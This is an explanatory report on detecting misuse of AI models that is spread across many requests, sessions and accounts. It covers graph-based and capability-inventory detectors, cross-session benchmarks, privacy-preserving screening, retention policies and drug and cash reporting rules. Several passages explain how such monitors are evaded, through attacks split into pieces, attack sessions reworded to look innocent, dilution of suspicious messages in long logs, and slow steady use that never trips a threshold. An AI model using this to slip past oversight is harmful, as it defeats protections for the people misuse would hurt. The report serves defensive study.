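When a user works through an agent, the provider may have a record of which tools the agent used, in what order, and how much data passed through them. In *FragBench*, Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026) tested whether such records could reveal attacks spread over several sessions. They reconstructed 24 cyber campaigns from published incident reports and had Claude generate harmless sessions for comparison.

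The detector builds a graph in which each point is a tool call or its result. It links two points if, for example, one is the result of the other, they come from the same session, or they mention the same file or web address. A file that appears everywhere creates only a weak link, because otherwise it would connect unrelated work. A program then collects linked points into chains.

Each point has 121 numerical features, which cover the tool the agent used, whether the call succeeded, the call's place in the session, the number of bytes in the request and reply, and a summary of the points linked to that point. None of the features describes the subject of the request in words. A classifier estimates how likely each point is to belong to an attack, and the chain's score is the highest of these estimates.

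The researchers report an F1 score, which combines precision P with recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

An F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. The seven classifiers tested had F1 scores between 0.878 and 0.956. Four of them used the graph directly and scored at least 0.936. The other three received the same features for each point but not the graph, and the best of them scored 0.905.

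These scores come from pooled data in which attacks are common. For one campaign with very few events, the best classifier's accuracy was 94.7%, but its F1 was 0.063. Nearly all the events in that test were harmless, so the classifier must have wrongly flagged about 5% of them. If it caught most of the attack, only about 3% of its flags were correct. A real service, where misuse is rare, would be more like this test than like the pooled results.

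Mehta and colleagues also warn that the generated harmless sessions may differ from the attacks in some way they did not measure, and that a classifier could have learned that difference instead. The training and test data contained different variations of the same campaigns, so the test did not cover a wholly new kind of attack.

### Summaries that hide individual users

Anthropic built Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes how a language model first extracts facts about each conversation, such as its topic or the user's task. Another model turns one of these descriptions into numbers, and k-means, a standard method, groups similar conversations. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats. A language model then names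 and summarises the groups and arranges them under broader headings. An analyst can go from "writing assistance" to something as specific as help with a dark comedy.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026) explains Clio's precautions at each stage. The first model has instructions to leave out personal details. Clio discards groups with few users or few conversations, for example fewer than 50. Finally, a model rates each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy, where 1 means it contains direct identifiers such as names. These precautions do not guarantee privacy, because *CLIOPATRA* presents a way to extract private information from the results.

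Clio doesn't need a list of dangerous subjects, so analysts can use it to find groups of similar requests that nobody expected. If thousands of people suddenly started asking for messages from invented charities, an analyst might notice before anyone had written a rule against such requests.

The precautions make Clio much less useful for finding one person. If all 1,260 outreach messages came from a single account and formed a separate group, Clio would discard that group for having too few users. If they joined a larger group about fundraising, the analyst would see a summary that one fraudster had barely affected. To act against an account, a provider needs something narrower, such as the account-level summaries that Anthropic uses for enforcement.

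### Matching against a hidden list

The best-developed example of a hidden list comes from biology. Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences. As *CRC-Screen* (2026) describes, they normally check for similarity to published sequences from pathogens and toxins and pass any matches to staff. Outsiders can therefore consult the list, and staff may read an order that the customer regards as a trade secret.

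*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, which is designed to avoid both problems. The DNA company's software cuts each order into short pieces of fixed length, converts them into hashes, and sends the hashes to a database that contains only the hashes of dangerous pieces. If two hashes match, the pieces are the same.

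An ordinary hash would not keep a short piece of DNA secret, because anyone could hash every possible piece and look for a match. SecureDNA therefore mixes a secret key into the hash. Separate servers hold the key and apply it without revealing the piece to their operators. For a simplified example, suppose the piece is the number 3 and the key is 5, so the keyed hash is 3⁵ = 243. The company making the DNA squares its number and sends 9. The key server returns 9⁵ = 59,049. The company takes the square root and gets 243, without learning the key or sending the 3. In this example the server's operator could easily guess 3 from 9, so real systems use arithmetic in which the disguised number reveals nothing about the original.

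SecureDNA protects the key by splitting it among several servers, so that using it requires, for example, any three out of five. The servers also limit how many pieces a company can submit. Without that limit, someone could submit every possible piece and reconstruct the list from the matches. Each query would be permitted, and only an enormous number of them would do harm. The system also counts each certificate holder's matches, because an unusual number or pattern could reveal an attempt to reconstruct the list.

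Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on more than 67 million base pairs from real orders. It flagged 0.91% of the genes and denied 0.41%. When the researchers checked the matches, they found no random false alarms. Every denied gene came from a pathogen closely related to the hazard it matched. But every hazard in the database was public at the time, so the test shows that the screening works, not how well the system would keep a list secret.

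A correct match doesn't establish bad intent either. The DNA in this test had been made for biological research and data storage, and a laboratory developing a vaccine may need sequences from a dangerous virus. SecureDNA lets a biosafety officer who knows the laboratory decide whether a researcher should have the material and issue a digital permit that exempts the researcher from specific denials.

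Exact matching suits DNA better than language. SecureDNA handles some variation by adding predicted variants of dangerous sequences to its list, but nobody could list every way of phrasing a request in English. A provider could hash a known set of forbidden documents or a particular scam text, but it would have no hash to match against an appeal that a fraudster has just invented.

### Magnet's list of capabilities

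Unlike methods that avoid using a list, *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) has experts write down what each kind of attack requires, then checks how much of it a user has obtained. For phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing their passwords, the list might include a form that captures login details, an email template and instructions for hosting a website.

After each session, a language model reads what the assistant produced and marks each capability on the list as present or absent. It reads only the assistant's outputs because a user can describe a request as homework or website maintenance, whereas a working login form is the same whatever the user calls it. Suppose that the three phishing items are in the order above and a user has three sessions:

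- The first produces a login form, recorded as (1, 0, 0).
- The second produces an email template, recorded as (0, 1, 0).
- The third produces another email template, also recorded as (0, 1, 0).

Magnet combines the records with a logical OR, which gives 1 in a position if any session has a 1 there. The inventory is therefore (1, 1, 0), or two of the three parts. Magnet flags the user once the inventory contains a certain fraction, chosen by the operator, of the parts of any one attack. With the fraction set at one half, Magnet would flag this user after the second session, while at 100% it would not have flagged them yet.

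The third session doesn't change the inventory, because 1 OR 1 is 1. Using OR helps against decomposition, since harmless conversations and repeated requests cannot dilute the record or push older evidence out of it. But it discards quantity, so a user who has obtained one email template has the same inventory as a user who has obtained 1,260. If Magnet added the records instead, the example would give (1, 2, 0), and the second number would keep rising. A provider could keep both versions with little extra storage.

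Isak and Dressman tested three detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately. Another, from *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), kept the 20 messages most similar to known attacks and judged them together.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
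| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Magnet's precision in the table was calculated from its recall and F1. Most of the improvement came from remembering earlier sessions in any form. Magnet's recall was a further three percentage points higher, a difference of about five scenarios if half of the 336 were attacks. When the researchers repeated one session's messages up to 25 times, Magnet's recall varied between 62% and 73%. Exact repeats should leave the inventory unchanged, so some of this variation probably came from the language model producing different output from the same material.

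Under the same assumption about the mixture, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless scenarios. At those rates, it would correctly flag 75 of the 100 misusers in the earlier example of a million accounts, and wrongly flag about 36,000 other accounts. The rate of wrong flags might be lower for ordinary customers, because some of the harmless scenarios were failed attacks, which are probably harder to classify than everyday conversations.

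Isak and Dressman acknowledge that Magnet can find only attacks whose parts somebody has listed in advance, and their experiments cover just two kinds of harm, phishing and incendiary devices. Innocent work can also match the list. A charity building a website for its donors may ask for a login form, an email template and hosting instructions, which are the three parts of the phishing example.

### Whether the content can be ignored

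For some resources, the harm depends entirely or almost entirely on the total amount used or bought. If a service is running out of computing capacity, the provider can slow the heaviest users without knowing what they are working on. If a concert hall wants to spread tickets among many fans, it can limit each buyer to eight. Reading the buyers' messages would intrude on them and hardly improve the decision. A seller cannot distinguish a teacher from a reseller by counting purchases, but it can limit sales without accusing anybody.

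Fundraising emails are different because their number is only evidence of misuse. A neighbourhood newsletter that spreads by word of mouth and an investment fraud that grows because its victims are paying may both double every day and use a template. A person or a program has to read the messages to find out which one promises a guaranteed return of 20% a month.

FragBench is consistent with this, even though its detectors separated attacks from ordinary work using numerical features, because a record of the tools an agent used roughly describes its task. An agent that searches a network leaves a different record from one that formats a spreadsheet. But two agents that write and send emails leave nearly the same record, even if one is sending a newsletter and the other is committing fraud, because the difference is in the text of the emails. A provider that relies on tool records is still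 using a short summary of the content.

When even the text does not show whether a charity exists, a reviewer may have to check another source, such as a public register.

### A blind alarm followed by a narrow inspection

A provider can use volume, timing or similarity to choose which accounts to inspect, and read content only in those. One drawback of inspecting every account is that most activity is innocent and can trigger false alarms. In the benchmark from *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, about 1,000 of roughly 1,100 sessions contain no attack, so most of the chances for false alarms are in those sessions if a classifier reads every turn.

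In the earlier example of a million accounts with 100 misusers, suppose that inspecting an account's content identifies a misuser 75% of the time and wrongly flags an innocent account 1% of the time. The provider could inspect every account, or only those with the earlier signal, which appeared in 80% of misusing accounts and 1% of the others. It could also select accounts for inspection using a looser signal that appears in 95% of misusing accounts and 10% of the others.

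| Accounts inspected | Number inspected | Misusers found | Innocent accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 75 | about 10,000 |
| Those with the strict signal | 10,079 | 60 | about 100 |
| Those with the loose signal | 100,085 | 71 | about 1,000 |

Compared with inspecting every account, using the strict signal finds 15 fewer misusers, but the provider reads about 1% as many accounts and wrongly flags about 1% as many innocent ones. The loose signal finds most of those 15 but requires ten times as much reading as the strict one. For email fraud, the strict signal looks like a good choice. For misuse that could kill many people, a provider might reasonably inspect every account instead.

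The table assumes that the two stages make independent mistakes, which is optimistic. Innocent accounts that reach the inspection have unusually fast-growing or repetitive requests, which may also make the inspecting program more likely to flag them. If it wrongly flagged 5% of them instead of 1%, the strict signal would lead to about 500 wrongful flags for the same 60 misusers.

The inspection can also find only misuse that first sets off the blind alarm. Someone who does serious harm with five requests a day is never inspected, however good the inspection is. The same applies to some of the later model-copying campaigns, in which individual accounts were no busier than an ordinary user's. For harms that do not require many requests, a provider therefore still needs checks on single requests.

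The reviewer needs to read only requests from the surge that triggered the alarm, not the account's whole history. If the messages are near-duplicates, one copy of the template and a few examples may be enough. If they vary, a random sample can still be informative. Suppose that 5% of the 640 messages on the sixth day are fraudulent and the rest are padding. A random sample of 30 has about a 79% chance of including at least one fraudulent message (1 − 0.95³⁰), and leaves about 95% of the messages unread.

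A program could remove names before a person reads the sample, as Clio's first stage does, and could answer a specific question, such as whether the messages ask strangers for money. But someone has to choose that question, so the provider still names a target, though it does so later and with examples to look at. This helps when nobody predicted the kind of misuse. A reviewer who expects fraud but finds invented dating profiles in the sample can recognise the problem even if it wasn't on a list.

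Inspection mostly affects heavy users, many of whom hold other people's private information. A hospital that sends 50,000 appointment reminders a month would set off almost any alarm based on volume. A sample of 30 reminders might include the names of 30 patients and the clinics they attend, though none of those patients has used the model or agreed to its provider's terms.

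## Whose requests are counted together, and for how long

A limit such as 1,000 messages has no definite meaning until the provider chooses a period and a counting unit, which is the session, account, organisation or group of accounts whose requests it adds together. A hospital's reminders may set off a volume alarm if the provider counts everything the hospital sends in a month, but not if it counts only one receptionist's requests.

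### One record, several totals

Suppose the account in the outreach example belongs to an organisation with nine other accounts, each of which requests a steady 50 outreach messages a day. The outreach account opened on the first day and makes its one daily request in a new session. At the end of the sixth day, the provider could arrive at any of these totals:

| Counting unit | Sixth day only | Last thirty days |
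|---|---|---|
| Largest single request | 640 | 640 |
| Largest single session | 640 | 640 |
| The outreach account | 640 | 1,260 |
| The whole organisation | 1,090 | 14,760 |

Only three of the eight totals exceed a limit of 1,000. The session total stays below it over any period, and if the account holder asked for every message separately, the largest single request would be for one message. The account total exceeds the limit over thirty days but not over one day. The organisation's total exceeds it within a single day, the sixth, although the nine colleagues requested 450 of that day's 1,090 messages.

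Each colleague requested 1,500 messages in thirty days, more than the outreach account did, so a thirty-day limit of 1,000 flags all ten accounts, while a one-day limit of 1,000 flags none.

The provider could allow for the organisation's size by raising its limit to 20,000. The total of 14,760 would then be within the limit, and the outreach account would make up less than 9% of it. The account's growth would also be hard to notice, because its daily amount rose 32-fold while the organisation's rose only from 470 to 1,090. A CUSUM test of the organisation's daily total, with the same allowance as before and the colleagues' 450 messages a day as its baseline, would score 0.28 on the sixth day, below the alarm level of 5. The account's own score passed that level on the fifth day.

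### Counting too narrowly or too widely

Counting requests by session or account misses activity spread over several sessions, accounts or providers, so Anthropic had to group 24,000 accounts to detect the February model-copying campaigns.

Counting too many people's requests together blames people for what others did. A university might buy one licence for 5,000 students. If the provider applies a limit of 1,000 outreach messages a month to the whole licence, the university reaches it when one in five students asks for a single letter to an employer. A reseller's customers may have even less in common than the students, but their requests can arrive through one account.

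Business software often sends all its users' requests with one key, a secret code that identifies the business to the provider. If someone steals the key and uses it, their requests count towards the business's total. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company has seen involved enterprise customers' stolen credentials, so an organisation with a suspicious total may be the victim of a theft.

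In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, and later restored them. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), a partly machine-written incident record, attributes the mistake to automated safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude*, the suspension appeared to be a false positive, and a complaint posted on the company's behalf said the only way to appeal was an online form. Neither source explains what triggered the suspension, so it may have had nothing to do with how Anthropic counts requests. But because Anthropic acted against the whole organisation, all its employees lost access at once.

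OpenAI also acts against whole organisations. For GPT-5, it responds to repeated high-risk requests with an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, it ends the organisation's access.

A business can reduce this danger by attaching a user identifier to each request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends but does not require this, and suggests hashing the username or email address so that OpenAI can recognise a returning user without learning who they are. OpenAI can then send warning and deactivation notices about one identifier. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes the same arrangement for a gateway, a service that forwards developers' requests to several model providers.

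Identifiers are only as reliable as the business's records. For visitors who have not logged in, OpenAI lets the business send a session ID instead, so the count may restart with each visit. Magnet's per-user inventory of capabilities would restart too.

A provider can count requests by one unit, such as an organisation, and act against another, such as a single account. In the example, the organisation's daily total rose by 620 messages between the first day and the sixth, and the entire increase came from the outreach account. A provider could notice the increase, trace it to that account and review the account without disturbing the other nine.

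### An experiment with attacks spread over sessions

In April 2026, Ari Azarafrooz's *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* tested whether a detector works better when it looks across sessions. Its benchmark has 54 scenarios, each a log of many sessions with an agent. Each agent has a written policy that defines violations. For example, a customer-support agent may discuss orders but must not share credentials.

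In 26 scenarios, someone carries out an attack in pieces. The average attack has about four pieces, in a log of roughly 24 sessions. Another 14 scenarios contain only ordinary work.

The remaining 14 scenarios are hard benign cases, in which permitted work looks like an attack, so any flag on them is a false alarm. In seven, a long run of routine approvals ends with a request to approve one more thing. In the other seven, parallel agents each receive half of an instruction.

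Azarafrooz compared three detectors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first judged each session alone and flagged the whole scenario if any session looked bad. The second read the full log in order. The third read only the 50 messages that a ranking program rated most informative. Azarafrooz also prepared a second version of the benchmark, in which a language model reworded suspicious attack sessions to look more innocent.

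| What the detector read | Attacks found, original | Attacks found, reworded | Ordinary work flagged | Hard benign cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| The 50 top-ranked messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The model missed three of the original attacks that the session-by-session detector caught, even though the full log contained all the evidence. Even the longest log filled less than 15% of the text the model can read at once, so length was not the obstacle. Azarafrooz attributes the misses to dilution, meaning that a few suspicious messages had little effect on the model's output among so many ordinary ones.

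In the reworded version, the full-log detector missed six attacks that the session-by-session detector caught, but it also found five that were not evident from any single session. The same model found more attacks in both versions when most of the ordinary messages were removed first.

Reading sessions separately also produced the most false alarms, because one mistake is enough to flag a whole log.

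The hard benign cases are the most relevant to growing quantities, because a busy office could easily produce a long run of similar approvals. The full-log detector flagged half of the hard cases and none of the ordinary ones, so a low false positive rate on ordinary traffic may be a poor guide to the rate for customers whose work resembles misuse.

There are too few cases to rank the detectors with confidence. For the hard cases, the 95% confidence intervals are about 27% to 73% for the full log and 8% to 48% for the 50 messages. The data are artificial, and Azarafrooz tested models from only one company. The attacks are also mostly sequences of different steps, so the results do not measure how well the detectors would notice 1,260 similar emails.

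### What a wider count requires

A provider that counts requests by person, as rules on reporting cash count transactions, has to know when two accounts belong to the same person. An email address is weak evidence of identity. A payment card or an official document is stronger, but requiring one would exclude people who have neither and discourage those with a good reason to stay anonymous, such as someone asking about an embarrassing illness.

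Providers can check identity more thoroughly when they have few customers. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of the models the company considers powerful enough to need extra safeguards, restricts the Mythos series to approved partners. Approving every user of a public chat service would be much harder.

Without reliable identities, the provider has to link accounts by what they share, such as a payment card, a network address or unusual timing. Even a very accurate rule can make many mistakes because there are so many pairs of accounts to compare. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a rule that wrongly links one pair in a billion creates about 500 false links.

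Links also form chains, since account A may share a card with B, and B an address with C. If each link has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all the links in a chain of ten are right only about 60% of the time. A provider that added up all the requests in such a chain would often blame someone for a stranger's requests. It could instead treat a shared card as a reason to review two accounts together, and wait for other evidence before combining their totals.

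To count requests across providers, companies would have to exchange records under a shared identifier. Hashed email addresses could work, but each company would still learn which of its customers also use a rival. Mistakes would also spread. If two providers had acted on one shared flag, Belo's employees could have lost access to both services at once. Companies do share some information. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* mentions information from "trusted security and safety partners" but does not name them. Anthropic's case against the model-copiers also relied partly on what other companies had seen.

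### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

A detector can read earlier requests only if someone has stored them. Many business customers have zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep prompts or answers after replying. The table gives the main terms for developers and businesses, from OpenAI and from Anthropic's *API and data retention* and related pages.

| Arrangement | Where prompts and answers are | Conditions |
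|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | In OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | Outside those logs | OpenAI must approve the customer |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage that the customer controls | Automated systems look for misuse |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | In encrypted logs at OpenAI | No human review unless the law requires it |
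| OpenAI, Safety Retention | At OpenAI, if a classifier flags them | Staff may read them |
| Anthropic, Covered Models | At Anthropic or a cloud company for at least 30 days | Longer for a safety investigation or by law |
| Anthropic, legacy zero retention | Nowhere after the reply | Excludes Covered Models unless Anthropic agrees |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In storage that the customer controls | Automated systems look for misuse |

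OpenAI can impose Private Retention or Safety Retention on particular customers for particular models, with written notice. For Anthropic's other models, the developer documentation says that the company does not retain conversation content by default, while *How long do you store my organization's data?* says that it deletes data within 30 days, with exceptions for law and enforcement.

These arrangements can split one customer's record. OpenAI lets an organisation choose different settings for different projects, and Anthropic lets one workspace turn on 30-day retention while the others keep zero retention. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the retained data stays with the cloud company. A provider may therefore be able to read last week's requests from one department but not from another.

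Under zero retention, a provider can still do some kinds of counting because it has billing records. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these arrangements. It could in principle store "640 outreach messages" and delete the text, which is enough for a running total or a CUSUM score. But if that total or score triggered an alert, a reviewer could not read the messages behind it.

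### Objections to retention

Anthropic introduced the 30-day retention rule in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that may appear only across many requests. Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a risk report quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

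Some customers objected to the storage of their data, because a business that lets another company hold its data may have to notify its own customers, change contracts and audit that company. Other customers objected to human review, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal documents, drug-safety reports and other confidential material.

Anthropic first responded by limiting access to the retained conversations. By default, no employee can read them. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. These precautions address the concern that staff will browse through conversations, but they do not help a law firm that is not allowed to show a document to any outsider.

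OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI's existing checks for zero-retention customers assess each interaction separately. Under the new system, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, but a customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the content.

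Anthropic then announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes this as a reversal less than three months after the retention rule began. Customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of that data and sends any flags to the customer, without Anthropic's staff needing to read anything.

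Until the system is ready, Anthropic offers eligible customers zero retention on Fable models for internal business use. Its real-time classifiers still apply. Anthropic had argued that analysing each interaction and immediately discarding it was not enough, so it is apparently accepting some loss of detection for these customers.

Customer-held storage suits a bank worried about stolen credentials or a dishonest employee, because the bank wants to know about misuse and can investigate it. It works poorly when the customer is the fraudster, who would receive the warning, though OpenAI still gets a category and severity it can act on.

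It is also unclear how well either system could compare customers when each customer controls its own data. OpenAI gives coordination across accounts as one reason for Private Safety Processing, but does not explain in its announcement how the system would join records from unrelated customers.

### When old requests should stop counting

The best period for counting requests depends partly on how long earlier requests continue to matter. Computing capacity that someone used yesterday does not slow the service today, so a period of minutes may be enough. Earlier purchases of concert tickets matter until the concert. Information stays useful for longer. The employee who needs six answers to work out a colleague's salary learns just as much by asking over a year as in an afternoon. There is a case for never resetting the total when requests could reveal a secret or help someone copy a model.

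Outreach messages fall in between. A message from last year does no further harm, but an account that has sent thousands may have an established purpose that helps explain today's request. A thirty-day window accounts for neither point. Like the seven-day window, it also never flags slow, steady use.

The provider can keep an account's score for longer than it keeps the messages. If it multiplies the running total by 0.977 each night, old messages lose half their weight in about thirty days. The outreach account's score would be about 1,234 on the sixth day. If the account then stopped, the score would fall to about 617 after thirty days and 154 after ninety, long after the provider had deleted the messages. A charity that returned for next year's appeal would start with a score close to zero.

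Anthropic removes a consumer's chat within 30 days after the user deletes it. If a provider calculated totals from stored chats, the total would fall when deleted chats were removed. A separate count would not change, but the provider would be keeping a trace of chats the user had asked it to delete. It could reasonably keep the daily number of requests for the rest of the counting period and then delete that too.

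A record that a request looked suspicious can be kept much longer than the request itself. Anthropic's *Data retention policy*, which covers its Slack app, lets the company keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years and safety classification scores for up to seven. Long retention helps when misuse recurs at long intervals, but it also preserves mistaken flags. If an innocent user has a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged each year, the chance of at least one false flag over seven years is about 7%. A provider that counted old flags against people would therefore need to remove those a reviewer had cleared and give less weight to old ones nobody had checked.

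## Quantity limits for medicines, chemicals and cash

Drug wholesalers, banks and chemical sellers have judged lawful requests by their combined total for decades. Each pharmacy order or cash deposit is legal on its own, but a small share of customers use the total to do harm. US law gives drug wholesalers an open standard without a number, but sets a fixed number for cash and for one cold medicine. EU law on chemicals that people could use to make explosives relies heavily on the seller's judgement.

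### An open standard for drug wholesalers

US companies that supply pharmacies with opioids and other controlled drugs must run a system to identify suspicious orders, and must report those orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). By law, these may include orders of unusual size or frequency and orders that depart substantially from a normal pattern. The law doesn't define "unusual". DEA's *Suspicious Orders (SORS) Q&A* (2023) confirms that no federal law or regulation limits how much a pharmacy may order or requires wholesalers to set a threshold. Each wholesaler decides, without DEA's involvement, whether to have thresholds and how high to set them.

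In practice wholesalers need numbers, because a computer cannot look for "unusual" orders without them. DEA's *Knowing Your Customer/Suspicious Orders Reporting*, an archived page, describes a voluntary formula from the late 1990s that compares each customer with similar customers. Let Q be the total amount of a product that customers of one type bought over twelve months, and M the number of monthly purchases behind that total, counting each customer separately. The monthly limit is then

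F × Q / M,

where F is 3 for some products and 8 for others. If 40 pharmacies bought 480,000 tablets between them and each bought some every month, M is 480 and the average is 1,000. With F at 3, the limit is 3,000 tablets a month. A pharmacy that usually buys 200 could increase its orders fifteenfold before reaching the limit, while one that has always needed 3,500 would exceed it every month.

The wholesaler Masters Pharmaceutical instead compared each pharmacy with its own past. For each drug, its program set the limit at the pharmacy's highest monthly total in the previous six months. If the pharmacy ordered more than that in any 30-day period, the program held the latest order for staff to examine. It also held orders that came unusually often or at unusual times.

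A limit of this kind catches growth early, but it also holds many orders that are high only by chance. Suppose a pharmacy's sales of a drug vary from month to month with no overall trend. Each month's total then has a one in seven chance of being higher than the previous six. If the pharmacy buys ten drugs and demand for each varies independently, at least one will exceed its previous six totals in about 79% of months. Applied to days instead of months, the same rule would hold the outreach account's request every day from the second onwards, whether the sender was the charity or the fraudster.

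#### The Masters ruling

The DEA revoked Masters' licence to sell controlled drugs because the company had not reported suspicious orders. An administrative judge had sided with Masters on the main legal question. The judge reasoned that the company had to report a held order only if its staff thought the pharmacy was probably diverting the drugs from the legal supply to the illegal market. The head of the DEA disagreed because suspicion requires far less evidence than probability.

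In *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (Pillard, 2017), a federal appeals court upheld the DEA's decision. An order that departs from a six-month trend is unusual in the ordinary sense of the word, so the court treated every held order as suspicious unless staff investigated and dispelled the suspicion. Masters' own rules required staff to phone the pharmacy for an explanation, check it independently, and compare the order with what the pharmacy had recently dispensed. On hundreds of occasions, staff neither completed these steps nor reported the order. Sometimes they deleted a held order or reduced it until it no longer triggered the hold.

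The ruling sets a low standard of evidence. In the earlier example of a million accounts, fewer than 1% of those flagged were misusing the service, but under the court's reading each flagged account would count as suspicious until somebody checked it. That standard is reasonable if the consequence is a phone call or a report, but it would be a poor basis for closing accounts.

#### Lawful surges

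In June 2020, after looting in several US cities, wholesalers needed to know how to treat pharmacies that suddenly ordered far more than usual. DEA's *Civil Unrest Q&A Suspicious Order Reporting* recognises two legitimate reasons for such a surge: replacing stolen or damaged stock, and serving the customers of a neighbouring pharmacy that had closed. The reporting rule still applied, so wholesalers had to look into each unusual order and report it if they could not establish that it was legitimate.

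When a pharmacy closes, its neighbours' larger orders can look suspicious partly because the wholesaler counts by pharmacy rather than by town. Suppose a town has three pharmacies of equal size and one closes. If the other two share its customers equally, each needs 50% more stock, although the town uses no more medicine than before. A wholesaler that compared each pharmacy's orders only with that pharmacy's past orders would flag both as suspicious.

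#### The rule proposed in 2020

DEA proposed a more detailed rule in the Federal Register's *Suspicious Orders of Controlled Substances* (2020). A wholesaler that received an order in suspicious circumstances could either report and refuse it immediately or investigate. If it resolved every concern within seven days, it could ship the order without reporting it but would have to keep a record of the investigation. Otherwise, it would have to report and refuse the order. Wholesalers would have to consider the customer's characteristics as well as the size, pattern and frequency of the orders.

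The rule was apparently still a proposal in 2026. The Department of Justice's *Withdrawal of Rulemaking Actions* (2025) cancelled 54 planned or proposed rules, but not this one. DEA's list of regulatory actions since June 2026 included a 60-day notice about suspicious orders, dated 29 July, but no final rule.

DEA's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions* estimates that the proposal would produce 67,768 reports of suspicious orders a year and 271,072 responses about orders received in suspicious circumstances. The second figure is exactly four times the first, so DEA probably assumed the ratio instead of counting. The reports and responses together would take about 100 companies some 90,000 hours a year.

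### Missed diversion and refused patients

The open standard failed to prevent large-scale diversion. Between 2007 and 2012, wholesalers shipped 780 million hydrocodone and oxycodone pills to West Virginia, more than 400 per resident, and 1,728 people there died of overdoses involving these two drugs. DEA's 2020 proposal lists how companies had failed. Some had no system for finding suspicious orders, and others relied on rigid formulas that could miss them. Some sent reports at the end of the month, after filling the orders, and others reported an order as suspicious but shipped it anyway.

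The agency also made limited use of the information it did receive. GAO's *Drug Control* (2020), an audit for Congress, found that about 1,250 companies sent DEA records of more than 72 million transactions a year. The agency analysed these mainly to support investigations by its local offices, and it did not continuously run programs to flag possible diversion. Some local offices kept reports of suspicious orders in paper folders that could not be searched electronically. A more sensitive threshold might therefore have produced more reports without helping the agency detect diversion.

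In 2021, the three largest US wholesalers, AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson, agreed to a $21 billion settlement over their role in the opioid crisis. It requires them to set order thresholds for each pharmacy, based partly on its past orders and on those of similar customers in the region. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), these requirements last ten years. Bloomberg Law's *Xanax and Adderall Access Is Being Blocked by Secret Drug Limits* (2023) reports that the limits took effect in July 2022 and that they flag and sometimes block orders for opioids and for other medicines, such as Xanax, for anxiety, and Adderall, for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

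The new thresholds affected legitimate patients. Wholesalers cancelled tens of thousands of orders, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by the Partnership to End Addiction (2023). In a survey, California psychiatrists gave dozens of accounts of patients whose prescriptions went unfilled. Fortune (2023) quotes a New York pharmacist, Richard Glotzer, who said he had no way to order drugs that his legitimate patients needed. The limits were secret, so pharmacists could not plan around them or explain in advance why a larger order was justified.

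The Congressional Research Service says the thresholds have reportedly made some pharmacies hesitant to order buprenorphine, an opioid that doctors prescribe to treat opioid addiction, or to fill prescriptions for it. There was also a new, lawful reason for demand to grow at about the same time. The Healthcare Distribution Alliance's *Expanding Access to Medications for Opioid Use Disorder (MOUD)* explains that a law signed in December 2022 ended the special waiver that doctors needed to prescribe such medicines and the limit on how many patients each could treat. A pharmacy near a growing clinic would need more buprenorphine than before, and a threshold based on its past orders would flag the increase. A limit meant to prevent overdoses could therefore cause some, because patients who cannot get the medicine may go back to street opioids.

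These reports do not show how many patients went without medicine, or how many of the cancelled orders would have led to diversion. The United States also had a shortage of Adderall then, which would have left some prescriptions unfilled even without the thresholds. But the wholesalers' incentives make overcaution likely. They had paid billions of dollars for shipping too much, and a pharmacy had little recourse if it lost a legitimate order. DEA's 2023 guidance made clear that the agency had not set the limits, but it did not require the wholesalers to raise them.

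### A fixed number for cash

US banks must file a report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. A bank must add transactions together if it knows they are by or for the same person. It files the report whether or not it suspects wrongdoing, and it can complete the transaction as usual. Banks can exempt certain established businesses that regularly handle large amounts of cash.

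The count starts again every day, so in 1986 Congress made it a crime to split cash transactions to avoid a report. This offence, known as structuring, depends on the person's purpose, so someone can commit it even with money they earned honestly.

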